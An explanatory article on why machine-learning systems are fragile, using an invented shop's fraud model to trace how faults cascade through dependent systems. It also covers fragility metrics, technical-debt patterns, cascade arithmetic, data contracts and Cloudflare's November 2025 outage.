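# Fragility of machine-learning systems: how model failures spread and which design choices cause them

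## What fragility means in a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system is software in which at least one component, the model, learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Data feeds supply the model's inputs, other programs act on its outputs, and people run the whole system. Such a system is fragile if a modest fault, change or stress tends to do disproportionate harm to it or to whatever depends on it. For example, when someone renames a database column or customers start shopping at different hours, a system several steps away can stop working or, often worse, keep running and produce wrong results.

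An invented online shop has a fraud model that scores 100,000 orders a day for how likely each is to be fraudulent. It flags 2% of them, so 2,000 orders a day go to a review team that can handle 3,000. The payment system also uses the scores to decide which payments to let through, and a second model uses them to set customers' credit limits. All of these are dependent systems, meaning systems, teams or processes that use the model's output, directly or through another system. The finance department has also built a forecast on the scores. The forecast is an undeclared consumer, a dependent system that the fraud model's owners do not know about, because nobody told them.

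On an ordinary day the review team has room for 1,000 more orders, and nothing about the arrangement looks fragile.

### Robustness, resilience and brittleness

Robustness is the ability to keep working acceptably when inputs or conditions change. Resilience is the ability to recover after a failure. *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) illustrates robustness with a building designed to withstand an earthquake of a particular magnitude. The building's performance is unchanged up to that magnitude but drops fast beyond it. A system can therefore be robust to every condition its designers planned for and still be fragile to slightly more severe ones. Similarly, the shop's review team can easily handle 3,000 flagged orders, but every order after that goes unreviewed.

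Mujumdar and colleagues also give formal definitions for machines that follow a plan, or sequence of actions, to reach a goal. They define a hazard as an event that forces the machine from one state into another.

- A plan is fragile if it passes through a state where a hazard can strike and leave the machine with no way to reach the goal.
- A plan is robust if it never passes through a state where a hazard can strike.
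- A plan is resilient if, after any hazard on its path, some other plan still leads to the goal.

They extend these definitions from single plans to whole systems, which implies that a system that is either robust or resilient is not fragile. *A Framework for Fragility* (Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues, 2025), which covers banks and states as well as bridges, argues however that a thing can be both fragile and resilient if it fails easily but recovers quickly.

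The two sides disagree because they define failure differently. Mujumdar and colleagues say the machine fails when it cannot reach its goal, so a detour does not count as failure. Margalef and colleagues say it fails when damage passes a set threshold, whatever happens afterwards. The second definition is probably more useful for the shop. If the payment system turns away good customers for a morning, the shop has been harmed even if everything works again by lunch.

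Brittleness is a narrower idea. The glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* calls a system "brittle" if it works well in good circumstances but breaks down dramatically on slightly unexpected inputs. The causes it lists include a very restricted domain of expertise, a limited range of training data, and designers assuming, for example, that people always type correct grammar.

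Brittleness concerns how a component responds to its inputs, while fragility also includes everything downstream, so a system can have one without the other. The shop could tolerate a brittle fraud model if it had a good fallback, a simpler way of working that takes over when the model fails. It could also be fragile even if its fraud model judged every order correctly, because a real wave of fraud would produce more flags than the team could review.

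### From fault to error to failure

The terms for how a failure starts and spreads predate modern machine learning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

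A fault can lie dormant, causing no error until a particular input activates it. Many errors never cause a failure, because a redundant component compensates for them or the program overwrites the bad value before using it.

Suppose the code that prepares the fraud model's inputs treats a blank account age as zero days. That is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as every order arrives with the field filled in. Then an update to the shop's phone app stops it from sending account ages. The model's inputs now list every app customer's account as zero days old, which is an error. The error becomes a failure when the model outputs high fraud scores for those customers' orders.

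To the payment system, the wrong score is an external fault. The central point of Avižienis and colleagues' scheme is that when component A serves component B, A's failure is an external fault for B, which enters B at the interface where B receives the service. The payment system then holds a wrong list of risky orders (an error) and blocks good customers (a failure). That failure is in turn a fault for any system that relies on completed payments. A failure that causes further failures in dependent systems is a cascading failure.

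How the three terms apply depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The fraud model's high scores are a failure if the system is the model alone, but only an internal error if it is the whole shop, because no customer has noticed anything yet. Two teams can disagree about whether "the system failed" just because they have drawn different boundaries.

The payment system is also partly at fault. Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault does harm only where the receiving system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows the harm. Here the payment system accepts any score in the valid range and never checks whether today's scores resemble yesterday's. An engineer can therefore stop the failure from spreading either by correcting the system that sends the scores or by making the payment system check them more carefully. The paper defines trust as accepted dependence,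 and adds that the acceptance may be unthinking. A system that makes no provision for its supplier's failures therefore trusts the supplier, whether or not anyone decided that it should. The finance forecast trusts the fraud model in this sense.

*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives a railway example that follows the same pattern. A badly calibrated vibration sensor on a train's wheel assembly leads a model to predict defects that don't exist. The operator then reschedules trains unnecessarily, which causes delays across the network.

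Neither chain includes an alarm. A silent failure here is wrong output that arrives in the normal form, with no error signal. The older literature can use the term differently. For Avižienis and colleagues, a silent failure means that no output arrives at all, and they would call the shop's problem an unsignalled content failure. The difference matters in practice because a dependent system can notice that output is missing but has no sign that a plausible number is wrong.

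One fault can also make several supposedly separate components fail together, in which case it is called a common cause. If the shop's credit-limit model reads the same blank account ages as its fraud model, both go wrong at once and in the same direction, so checking one against the other would show agreement. Avižienis and colleagues note that such related faults generally produce similar errors, which the detection mechanisms in use cannot tell apart.

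### Why the word has no agreed definition

The terms for faults and failures are fairly settled. "Fragility" is not, and people who write about AI use it for different things.

One use of "fragility" ties the term to neural networks, which are models made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths come from training. In *Fragility in AIs Using Artificial Neural Networks*, a viewpoint in *Communications of the ACM*, Johnson and Bullock (2023) write about AI systems that include neural networks and suggest ways to make such systems less fragile.

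The term is also used in discussions of accidents. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called the machine learning of the time "profoundly fragile" in some respects. They worried that AI tools could "unpredictably fail, potentially crippling the systems in which they are embedded". They divided such failures into failures of robustness (unusual input causes a malfunction), specification (the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers meant) and assurance (nobody can adequately monitor or control the system in operation).

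Arnold and Toner count two different invented scenarios as AI accidents. In the first, an engineer at a grid operator accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed. A power company's software interprets the data as a surplus of electricity and shuts down several large plants within seconds, which blacks out the region. In the second, the company has added checks that discard bad data. This time the data are correct, but a record five-week heat wave raises prices, and the software drives the turbines past their physical limits because its objective doesn't account for wear and tear. The first scenario is a clear case of disproportionate harm from a modest fault. The second is arguable, since the heat wave was more than a modest stress.

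*AI Using Standards to Mitigate Risks*, a document on AI in national security, includes fragility in a checklist of eight qualities for algorithms, alongside reliability and vulnerability. To use the checklist, an evaluator has to measure fragility separately from the other qualities, which is hard without defining what counts as a failure.

Margalef and colleagues build their whole account on that requirement. They define fragility as the ease with which an object fails and call a precise definition of failure a "non-negotiable first step", since any vagueness in it passes straight into the measurement. One of their measures is critical stress, the least stress that produces failure. For the shop the answer depends heavily on the definition:

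- If failure means that any flagged order goes unreviewed, the critical stress is just over 3,000 flagged orders a day, or a flag rate just over 3%.
- If failure means that fraud losses exceed some sum of money, the critical stress could be much higher, because most flagged orders may turn out to be honest.
- If failure means that good customers cannot pay, the review load is the wrong stress to measure in the first place.

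Four other kinds of measure are the damage observed, the probability of failure at a given stress, the overall probability of failure, and composite indices that combine many indicators. Measures that reflect less of how failure happens are easier to build but give less information about what to fix.

They also distinguish fragility from risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. Something that breaks easily but without consequences is fragile but not a risk. This distinction is hard to apply to machine learning. A fraud model misjudges some orders every day, and if each misjudged order counts as a failure, every model is fragile and the term no longer distinguishes one model from another. Defining fragility by disproportionate harm brings it closer to risk, but this seems worthwhile because builders need to know which of the many small errors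 will grow.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems, in which small changes in how the components interact can produce very different overall effects.

### A test for disproportionate harm

"Disproportionate" can be made exact. Among the general formulations of fragility, Margalef and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Nassim Taleb and Raphael Douady. The test associated with their work compares a steady stress with a stress that swings around the same average:

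H = [f(x + d) + f(x − d)] / 2 − f(x)

Here x is the usual level of stress, d is the size of the swing, and f is a benefit that the system delivers at a given stress. If the benefit changes in proportion to the stress, the system gains on one side of the swing what it loses on the other, and H is zero. A negative H means that variation itself harms the system. A positive H means that the system gains from variation, which Taleb named antifragility. For a smooth f, H is roughly half the second derivative of f times d squared, so the test measures curvature.

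In the shop, let f be the number of flagged orders that the team reviews in a day. Suppose the flag rate has crept up from 2% to 3%, so the load is now 3,000, exactly what the team can handle. If every day brings 3,000 flagged orders, the team reviews all of them. Now let the load alternate between 4,000 and 2,000. The mean is still 3,000, but the team reviews 3,000 orders on the heavy days and 2,000 on the light ones:

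H = (3,000 + 2,000) / 2 − 3,000 = −500

On average, 500 orders a day go unreviewed, although the mean load has not changed. This assumes that an order that misses its review ships anyway, so spare hours on light days cannot make up for the heavy days. A backlog that carries over would behave differently.

The result depends on where one applies the test:

| Mean load (x) | Swing (d) | Reviewed on heavy days | Reviewed on light days | Reviewed at a steady load | H |
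|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 2,000 | −500 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | −500 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

At the shop's normal load of 2,000, a swing of 1,000 does no harm because the spare capacity absorbs it. Someone who ran the test only at that load would pass the system, even though a rise of one percentage point in the flag rate would cause trouble. In the bottom row, where the mean load is 4,000, the team misses an average of 1,000 orders a day, but H is still zero because the swings don't change that average. The test measures only the harm that variation adds, so it doesn't detect harm that is there all the time.

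For a fixed capacity c, H is zero unless the swing d is larger than the gap between x and c. When d is larger, H equals minus half the excess. Trying several values of x and d is useful, especially values near any limit in the system.

The choice of f matters just as much. If f measures a harm, such as the number of orders missed, the signs flip and a positive H is the bad result. A test on f can also find only the failures that f measures. If the blank account ages had filled the review queue with orders from honest app customers, for example, the number of orders reviewed would have looked healthy while real fraud went through.

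### Five causes

The design choices that make a system fragile fall roughly into five groups:

1. Poor interoperability: systems that exchange data disagree about its format, meaning or timing, so that a harmless change on one side becomes a fault on the other.
2. Algorithms that do not suit the task: the method pursues the wrong objective, or it copes badly with distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use.
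3. The interaction of people and machines: the people who should catch mistakes trust the output too much, or get more of it than they can check.
4. Weak architecture: tight coupling leaves so little slack between components that a failure passes on before anyone can intervene, and there is no containment, meaning design measures that stop a failure from spreading.
5. Exposure to attack: someone deliberately supplies the input, the training data or the instructions that set off a fault.

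This is a working grouping, not a standard taxonomy. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, covers some of the same ground for autonomous machines. He argues that these machines have fault modes that other automation lacks, which come from the algorithms and how they perform in real situations, including dealings with people. He also argues that each fault mode may give an attacker a way in.

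The groups also overlap. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sorts the risks of people working with AI into six clusters and warns that the failures rarely occur in isolation. The blank account age, for example, began as a mismatch between the app and the model and spread because the payment system had no check. A fraudster who learned that the team was overloaded could also time an attack for that period.

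The remedies can also have conflicting effects. Loose coupling is an obvious remedy for weak architecture, but according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), sparse connections both limit how far a component's failure can spread and make the system less robust.

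## Tracing how one model's failure reaches other systems

To judge how far a failure could spread, an engineer needs a map of everything that uses the model's output and everything the model depends on. Many teams don't have one. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that five of the seven teams it studied had trouble tracing faults through their pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw data into a model's inputs and carry its outputs onward. They relied on memory and worked backwards by hand from the failure. One participant described "a pretty busy two weeks figuring out what happened" after a configuration change at the point where source data entered the system. The effect passed through several stages before anyone noticed a rise in false positives, the harmless cases that a model wrongly flags.

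### Drawing the map

The map starts with a list of consumers. Interviews and documentation identify the ones people remember. To find undeclared consumers, the engineer has to look for evidence of access in the logs of the service that returns the scores, the permissions on the tables that hold them, and the scheduled jobs that query those tables. At the shop, a nightly request from a finance department account would reveal that the forecast uses the scores.

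Logs can miss some of the people and systems that use a model's scores. A month of records can miss a job that runs once a quarter. If somebody copies the scores into a spreadsheet or a second table, the original's log won't show who reads the copy, so the readers of each copy have to be traced separately.

The list should also include whatever depends on the direct consumers. Software engineers call a dependency of a dependency "transitive". According to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on updates that break other people's software, breaks that spread through transitive dependencies are the largest single source of trouble for users.

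The map also has to extend upstream to the sources of the model's data. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) sorts pipeline failures into six classes, from bad data to infrastructure problems, and notes that in every class the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause. Diagnosis therefore depends on lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it.

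*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) works through an example of a model that predicts which customers are about to leave. The team sets up an alert for announced changes to the two tables that feed the model, which only helps if the tables' owners announce what they change. It also logs how the pipeline computes each input from those tables and sets limits on the predictions. A dashboard displays the model's age, because a failed retraining job can leave old scores in use without anyone noticing.

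Next to each consumer, the engineer records what it does when the output is missing, late, visibly wrong (a score of 47 on a scale from 0 to 1, say) or silently wrong. Suppose the shop's payment system has a fallback for missing scores, a fixed rule based on the size of the order and the age of the account. The record might then look like this:

| Consumer | Scores missing | Scores late | Scores visibly wrong | Scores silently wrong |
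|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system | Uses the fixed rule | Waits two seconds, then uses the fixed rule | Rejects the score and uses the fixed rule | Refuses good customers or accepts fraud |
| Review team | Sees an empty queue and calls the model's owners | Starts work late | Notices and calls the model's owners | Reviews the wrong orders |
| Credit-limit model | Keeps yesterday's limits | Keeps yesterday's limits | Stops with an error | Sets wrong limits |
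| Finance forecast | Counts the day as free of fraud | Leaves out the late orders | Averages the bad scores in with the rest | Predicts the wrong losses |

The payment system protects itself in the first three columns because it gets some sign of trouble, but no system is protected in the last column. The finance forecast is the weakest of the four because it treats a day without scores as a day without fraud, so even missing scores cause a silent failure. An engineer who knew only that the scores had stopped would not guess that finance was about to report less fraud.

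The engineer then marks every component that two or more systems share, such as a table, a code library or an upstream model, because a fault in it can make all of those systems fail. Suppliers do not always disclose these components. *Model Maps* (2026), a paper on the ancestry of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other developers build on), calls for better methods of inferring undisclosed dependencies, for example by recognising one model's fingerprint in another. Such methods produce a partial, probabilistic map, which can still help someone judge whether two vendors' products are really independent.

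The last things to mark are loops, which are paths that lead from the model's output back to its inputs or its training data. In the shop, one loop exists because the review team's decisions become training examples for the next version of the fraud model. Another runs through the customers. If the payment system refuses a large order, the customer may split it into several small ones, which changes the pattern of orders the model receives.

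One person is unlikely to know enough to draw all of this. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) describes seven projects, one of which detected card fraud for a company in the gaming industry. A small analysis team developed the models and handed the results to a different department, which built them into the payment systems. This arrangement separates the people who understand the scores from the people who know how they are used. Arpteg and colleagues also found few tools for analysing data dependencies. Seven years later, a team in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* reported that divided ownership of data, models and infrastructure still made it hard to build a single view of the whole system.

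### How a failure moves from one system to the next

The simplest route is direct use, in which another system acts on the wrong output as if it were correct. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software misclassified the situation, and the planning software began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is often sensible, so the planner may have worked as intended, given a false description of the road.

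In *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) propose checkpoints to stop failures spreading by this route. An agent is a model-driven program that takes actions with software tools. Its planner would not act on a model's output until the output had passed certain checks, such as a limit on the model's uncertainty. Output that failed a check would go to a person or trigger a fallback. This should help when the model's uncertainty is high, but it does much less against silent failure, because a model with corrupted input can be wrong with high confidence.

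Failures can also spread through overload, when a system that fails or produces too much of something shifts work onto whatever is connected to it. In an electrical grid, for example, the current from a failed line moves to other lines and may push them past their limits. With a model, the extra work may fall on people, the fallback, or the model's own servers. If every consumer that gets no answer retries three times, an overloaded service can receive up to four times its normal number of requests, and the retries can cause further failures.

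Wrong outputs can cause overload even if nobody believes them. The shop's reviewers might recognise every false flag as soon as they open it and still run out of time.

The slowest route is feedback, in which a model's wrong output shapes the data it later receives or learns from. This can happen in a card-fraud project like the one Arpteg and colleagues described. Analysts could check approved payments for later signs of abnormal play, but refused payments left no such evidence. If a model wrongly refuses honest customers, the company can't collect the data that would reveal the mistakes. The effects can also remain after the fault is fixed, because correcting the input doesn't change the training examples already stored.

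Xing and Lin describe an AI system as a stack of layers, with hardware at the bottom, models and data in the middle and agents at the top. Failures can spread within a layer or between layers, but Xing and Lin expect upward spread to be more likely because each layer needs the ones beneath it. This suggests mapping the shared lower layers first when time is limited.

### How models become tied together

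*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, is the standard account of why these connections build up. It borrows the idea of technical debt, the extra work that building software quickly creates later. The paper argues that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software plus a set of their own, which are hard to see in the code because they lie in the connections between components. It draws on the engineers' experience and does not measure how often each problem occurs. Four of its concepts help explain how failures spread.

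"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" uses "entanglement" for the way a model mixes its inputs together. If the distribution of one input changes and the model is retrained, the weight it gives to every other input may change too. The paper calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, retraining a shop's fraud model without account age could alter how strongly it reacts to the order amount, even if the order data stays the same. Combining several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Such combinations often work because the models make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining mistakes overlap more with those of the others.

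Sculley and colleagues describe undeclared consumers as a form of hidden tight coupling. Engineers under deadline pressure use the most convenient signal they can find, such as a model's scores in an open table. Any later change to the model, even an improvement, may then harm the systems that use it. Sculley and colleagues suggest access restrictions or formal service agreements, so that a team has to identify itself before it can read the output.

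A correction cascade begins when a team has a model for one problem, needs one for a slightly different problem, and trains a small model to correct the first one's output. Suppose the shop's fraud model scores gift-card orders 10 points too high out of 100, and the gift-card team trains a correction that subtracts 10. Later the fraud model's owners fix the original mistake. The correction still subtracts 10, so gift-card orders now score 10 points too low and more fraud gets through. When several corrections are stacked, improving any one component can make the whole system worse, and the owners may stop improving anything. Sculley and colleagues called this an "improvement deadlock". They suggested giving the original model enough information to tell the cases apart, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

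The paper distinguishes feedback loops by whether a team could find them in its own system. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. The team can weaken the loop by adding some randomness to decisions or by keeping part of the data away from the model's influence. The shop, for example, could let through a small random sample of high-scoring orders to see which are fraudulent, though this would allow some fraud.

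In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues gave the example of a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving either system changes what users click on, and those clicks change how the other behaves. The systems might belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' models react to each other's trades. Neither system reads the other's output, so access logs don't record the loop, and a dependency map made from those logs will miss it.

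### What the 2026 review adds

In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research that followed. They searched four databases for work published from 2015 onwards, found 1,351 results and kept 60 studies. From these they identified 31 types of technical debt and counted how many studies reported each.

Data problems were the most common, appearing in 27 of the 60 studies. This category covers untracked changes in data structure, missing values, and biased samples. Hidden feedback loops appeared in 9 studies, undeclared consumers in 6, and correction cascades and entanglement in 4 each.

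These numbers count studies that discuss a problem, so they aren't failure rates, and Tukur and colleagues warn that a low count doesn't mean low severity. The 60 studies include Sculley and colleagues' own paper, which adds one to each of the four counts, so only three other studies mention correction cascades or entanglement. Undeclared consumers may appear in few studies because they are rare in companies, or because researchers can't easily study a dependency that its owners don't know about.

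The review also defines some terms differently from Sculley and colleagues. It uses "correction cascade" much more broadly, for any fix that causes new defects elsewhere, not just for one model trained to correct another. For example, changing a cutoff in one model might disrupt a marketing system downstream. The review defines a hidden feedback loop as a model's output influencing its own later inputs, which includes what Sculley and colleagues called a direct loop.

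The review may be more useful here for linking undeclared consumers to security. An undeclared consumer can read a model's output because nobody controls access to it, and the same gap can expose sensitive data. Tukur and colleagues recommend letting only explicitly authorised systems read the output. A company that does this for security also gets a current list of the model's consumers.

They also use a hypothetical fraud model to illustrate data problems. A financial institution renames fields and adds new categories to its transaction records, but nobody tracks the change. The model then misreads its inputs and produces a surge of false positives. This example closely resembles the two-week search that the participant in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* described.

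### Chains and branches

Some simple arithmetic shows why small failure rates can add up to large ones. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and an error at any step ruins the result. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so four tasks in ten fail. Now add a check after every step that catches and repairs 80% of errors. The failure rate for each step drops from 5% to 1%, and

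0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

so only one task in ten fails. Xing and Lin describe this kind of compounding in agents, where a small misreading in an early step can grow over a long task without the user noticing.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. If one bad input upsets all ten steps, the errors cluster in the same tasks, and more than 60% of tasks finish without one. The 60% figure is also too low wherever later steps can correct or tolerate an earlier mistake. Shared causes make checks less effective, though, because a check that reads the same wrong field as the step it is checking could have a catch rate close to zero on that fault.

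Failures also branch, because one system can have many dependents. Let R be the average number of other systems that each failed system brings down. The first failure counts as 1. It brings down R others on average, those bring down R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If every system has three dependents, and each dependent has a 0.3 chance of failing when the system above it fails, then R is 0.9.

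| Chance that each dependent fails | R | Expected total of failed systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.32 | 0.96 | 25 |

Halving the chance from 0.30 to 0.15 cuts the expected total from 10 systems to about 1.8, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.32 increases the total to 25. A small change can therefore make a company much more fragile when its R is close to 1. When R reaches 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the formula no longer applies. In practice, the failure then tends to spread until something contains it or there are no more systems for it to reach.

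Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. When a system fails and each of its three dependents has a 0.3 chance of failing too, the chance that none of them fails is 0.7³, so about 34% of failures stop at the first system. An average of 10 must therefore include some very large cascades. A team that has seen only small incidents has weak evidence that the next one will be small.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

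- Each dependent fails or survives independently of the others. A common cause breaks this assumption.
- The chance of failure is the same everywhere and doesn't depend on what else has failed. In one of the models that Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2015), in *Towards an Algebra for Cascade Effects*, discuss, a component fails only when the number of failed neighbours reaches a threshold. A payment system might cope without fraud scores or without address checks but not without both. The first failure then does nothing, and the second does all the damage.
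- No failure reaches the same system twice. If two failed systems share a dependent, the formula counts it twice. If there is a loop, the failure can return to a system that engineers have already repaired.
- The layers of dependents never run out. A company with only five layers below the first system would expect 4.7 failures at R = 0.9, not 10.

Adam and colleagues state two further assumptions that most simple models of cascades share: the system never recovers by itself, and a worse starting state never leads to a better final one. Both can be false for software. Systems recover when programs restart or engineers restore old versions. The second assumption fails for the fraud model. A complete crash seems worse than a silent failure but does the shop less harm, because the payment system switches to its fixed rule after a crash.

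Few companies know their R, so a total from this formula would be an unreliable forecast. The formula is more useful for comparing designs, for example to see whether weakening each connection would help more than removing one. For a particular fault in a particular model, the engineer can follow the map instead. Following the map is especially necessary when the failure is silent. All four of the fraud model's known consumers would accept a plausible wrong score, so R for the first step is close to 4.

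### When euros become cents

The team that runs the shop's order database changes the amount field from euros to cents to avoid rounding errors. An order for €45 now arrives as 4,500. The field has the same name and still holds a positive number, so no program reports an error. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* classifies this as an upstream source change, specifically a change in what a field means.

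The fraud model has learned that expensive orders are riskier, and it now scores ordinary orders as if they were expensive. Its other inputs still keep most orders below the cutoff, but the share it flags rises from 2% to 12%, or from 2,000 orders a day to 12,000. If the amount of real fraud hasn't changed, at least 10,000 of those daily flags are false.

The payment system, which uses the scores directly, is the first to cause harm. Within seconds of the change, it starts refusing the orders with the highest scores, many of which now come from honest customers. Its fallback does not activate because every score is between 0 and 1. Correcting the field will not by itself bring back customers who have left for another shop.

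The review team is affected the same morning. It can check 3,000 orders a day, so 9,000 flagged orders ship without review. If reviewers pick orders at random, they see only a quarter of the flagged fraud they would normally have caught.

That night the credit-limit model uses the scores and lowers the limits of customers who have done nothing wrong. If it also uses the amount field directly, the apparent hundredfold increase in spending may push their limits up. The two errors work against each other, so monitoring only the average limit could miss thousands of individual limits that are too high or too low.

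The finance forecast goes wrong at the end of the month. Say the shop needs five days to find the cause. The forecast uses the average flag rate over 30 days:

(25 × 2% + 5 × 12%) / 30 ≈ 3.7%

A jump to 12% on a daily chart would probably have made someone suspicious, but a monthly figure of 3.7% looks like a real increase in fraud, and the finance department may set money aside for losses that won't occur. Sculley and colleagues recommended automatically alerting every downstream consumer when a model misses its service targets. Such an alert would reach the payment system, the review team and the credit-limit model, but it can't reach the forecast unless someone has already found the forecast in the logs and added it to the map.

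A simple limit on actions, which they also suggested, could have shortened the incident considerably. If orders arrive evenly through the day, the model normally flags about 83 an hour, and about 500 after the change. An alarm set at 200 would have gone off within the first half-hour, without anyone needing to know about currencies. It would also go off during a real wave of fraud, so a person would still have to find out which had happened.

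The last effect, and the easiest to forget, is on training data. If the shop's pipeline labels every refused order as fraud, the next version of the fraud model will train on thousands of honest orders mislabeled as fraud. Problems can also arise if the model is retrained while the field is still in cents and the database team then switches the field back to euros. The new model, trained on values like 4,500 for an ordinary basket, now receives 45 and treats it as 45 cents. Its fraud scores fall, it flags fewer orders, and fraud passes through a system that everyone believes they have just repaired. Sculley and colleagues warned of this general problem in 2015: a model may fit itself to a badly calibrated input and then fail when someone silently corrects it.

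The repair therefore has to cover every system the failure reached. While the engineers look for the cause, they can switch the payment system to its fixed rule by hand. Before they change the field back, they need to know which unit the current model was trained on. Afterwards they have to recalculate the credit limits set during those five days, send finance corrected figures, and remove or relabel the affected orders before retraining the model.

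## Checking the connections between systems

The switch from euros to cents was a failure of interoperability, and it went unnoticed because nobody had written down the unit. Testing the systems one at a time won't reveal this kind of failure, since each can work exactly as its own team intended, so engineers have to test the connection as well.

### Where connected systems disagree

Two systems can disagree at several levels:

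| Level | Example at the shop | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The phone app starts sending account age as the text "12 days" instead of the number 12 | Reject any value that isn't a whole number |
| Units and meaning | Account age changes from days since registration to days since the last login | Compare today's average with last week's |
| Timing | The credit-limit model runs before the day's last scores arrive | Put a time on each batch and refuse old or incomplete ones |
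| Size | A sale brings 300,000 orders, and a program built for 200,000 drops the rest | Compare the number of rows sent with the number received |
| Meaning of a score | After an update, half the orders scored 0.8 are fraudulent, where it used to be 80% | Compare scores with confirmed outcomes |

Format errors are the easiest to catch because a program can check each value separately. It can detect a change in meaning only by comparing the value with something else, such as last week's data.

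The last row concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the orders it scores at 0.8 turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose the payment system refuses 1,000 orders with that score. If the true share of fraud among them drops from 80% to 50%, the number of honest customers it turns away rises from 200 to 500, although every score still looks normal. Checking calibration is slow because the shop may wait weeks to learn which orders were fraudulent.

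### Contracts, validation, versions and staged release

A data contract is a written agreement between the team that produces some data and the teams that use it. For the shop's fraud scores it might contain these terms:

- **Format:** an order number and a score from 0 to 1. If there is no score, the field stays empty and never contains 0.
- **Meaning:** the score is the estimated probability of fraud, and the model's owners compare it with confirmed cases every month.
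- **Timing:** the score arrives within two seconds of the order.
- **Size:** the service handles up to 200,000 orders a day.
- **Changes:** users get 30 days' notice of any change, including improvements.

A contract has little effect unless software enforces it. With validation on receipt, the dependent system tests incoming data before using it, checking both single values and aggregates such as the daily flag rate. Its designers also have to decide what happens when a test fails, because otherwise the check can itself cause an outage. The system could keep using the last good data, switch to a fallback or alert a person.

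Versioned outputs carry a label identifying the model version that produced them. The model's owners can then run a new version alongside the old one so that each dependent system can switch when it is ready. Running both takes extra computing and maintenance, so the old version needs an end date.

In a staged release, a change reaches a small share of the traffic before the rest. If 1% of the shop's orders go to a new fraud model, that's 1,000 orders a day, of which it should flag about 20. A faulty model that flags 12% would produce 120 flags a day, which anyone would quickly notice. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would produce only 25 flags a day, and chance moves the daily count by four or five. Small failures therefore take much longer to detect in a small stage than large ones do.

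It also helps to release changes separately. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects fake medical images and repeatedly revised itself. In one round it accepted seven changes together, each of which had passed as safe on its own. Together they reversed the balance between the detector's accuracy on real images and on fakes, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten further rounds did not restore the earlier balance.

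### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers pages from many websites to their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score every request so that websites can block automated visitors. In November 2025, a faulty input file for this model disrupted much of the network for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published an account of the disruption the same day.

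The trouble began when engineers changed a database's permissions so that users could see details of underlying tables they could already use indirectly. Another program queried the same database for a list of columns, which it used to build the model's feature file, the list of inputs that the model considers. The query didn't specify which part of the database to search. This made no difference before the change, but afterwards the results also included columns from the underlying tables, so the file contained duplicates. The program relied on an assumption about the database that wasn't written into any contract.

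The file then went to every machine in the network. Cloudflare refreshed it every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. Speed was a reasonable goal, but it also let a bad file spread just as fast. Cloudflare's account doesn't mention testing the file on a few machines first.

The proxy, the software that handles each request, had memory set aside for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, so the limit seemed high enough, but the bad file exceeded it. (Cloudflare writes that the number of rows more than doubled, although 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference in its account.) The proxy checked the limit, but its programmers had not planned for a file that failed the check. The proxy could have kept using the previous file, but it crashed instead, and visitors saw error pages.

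Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash. It failed silently, giving every request a score of zero without showing customers any errors. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked large numbers of real visitors.

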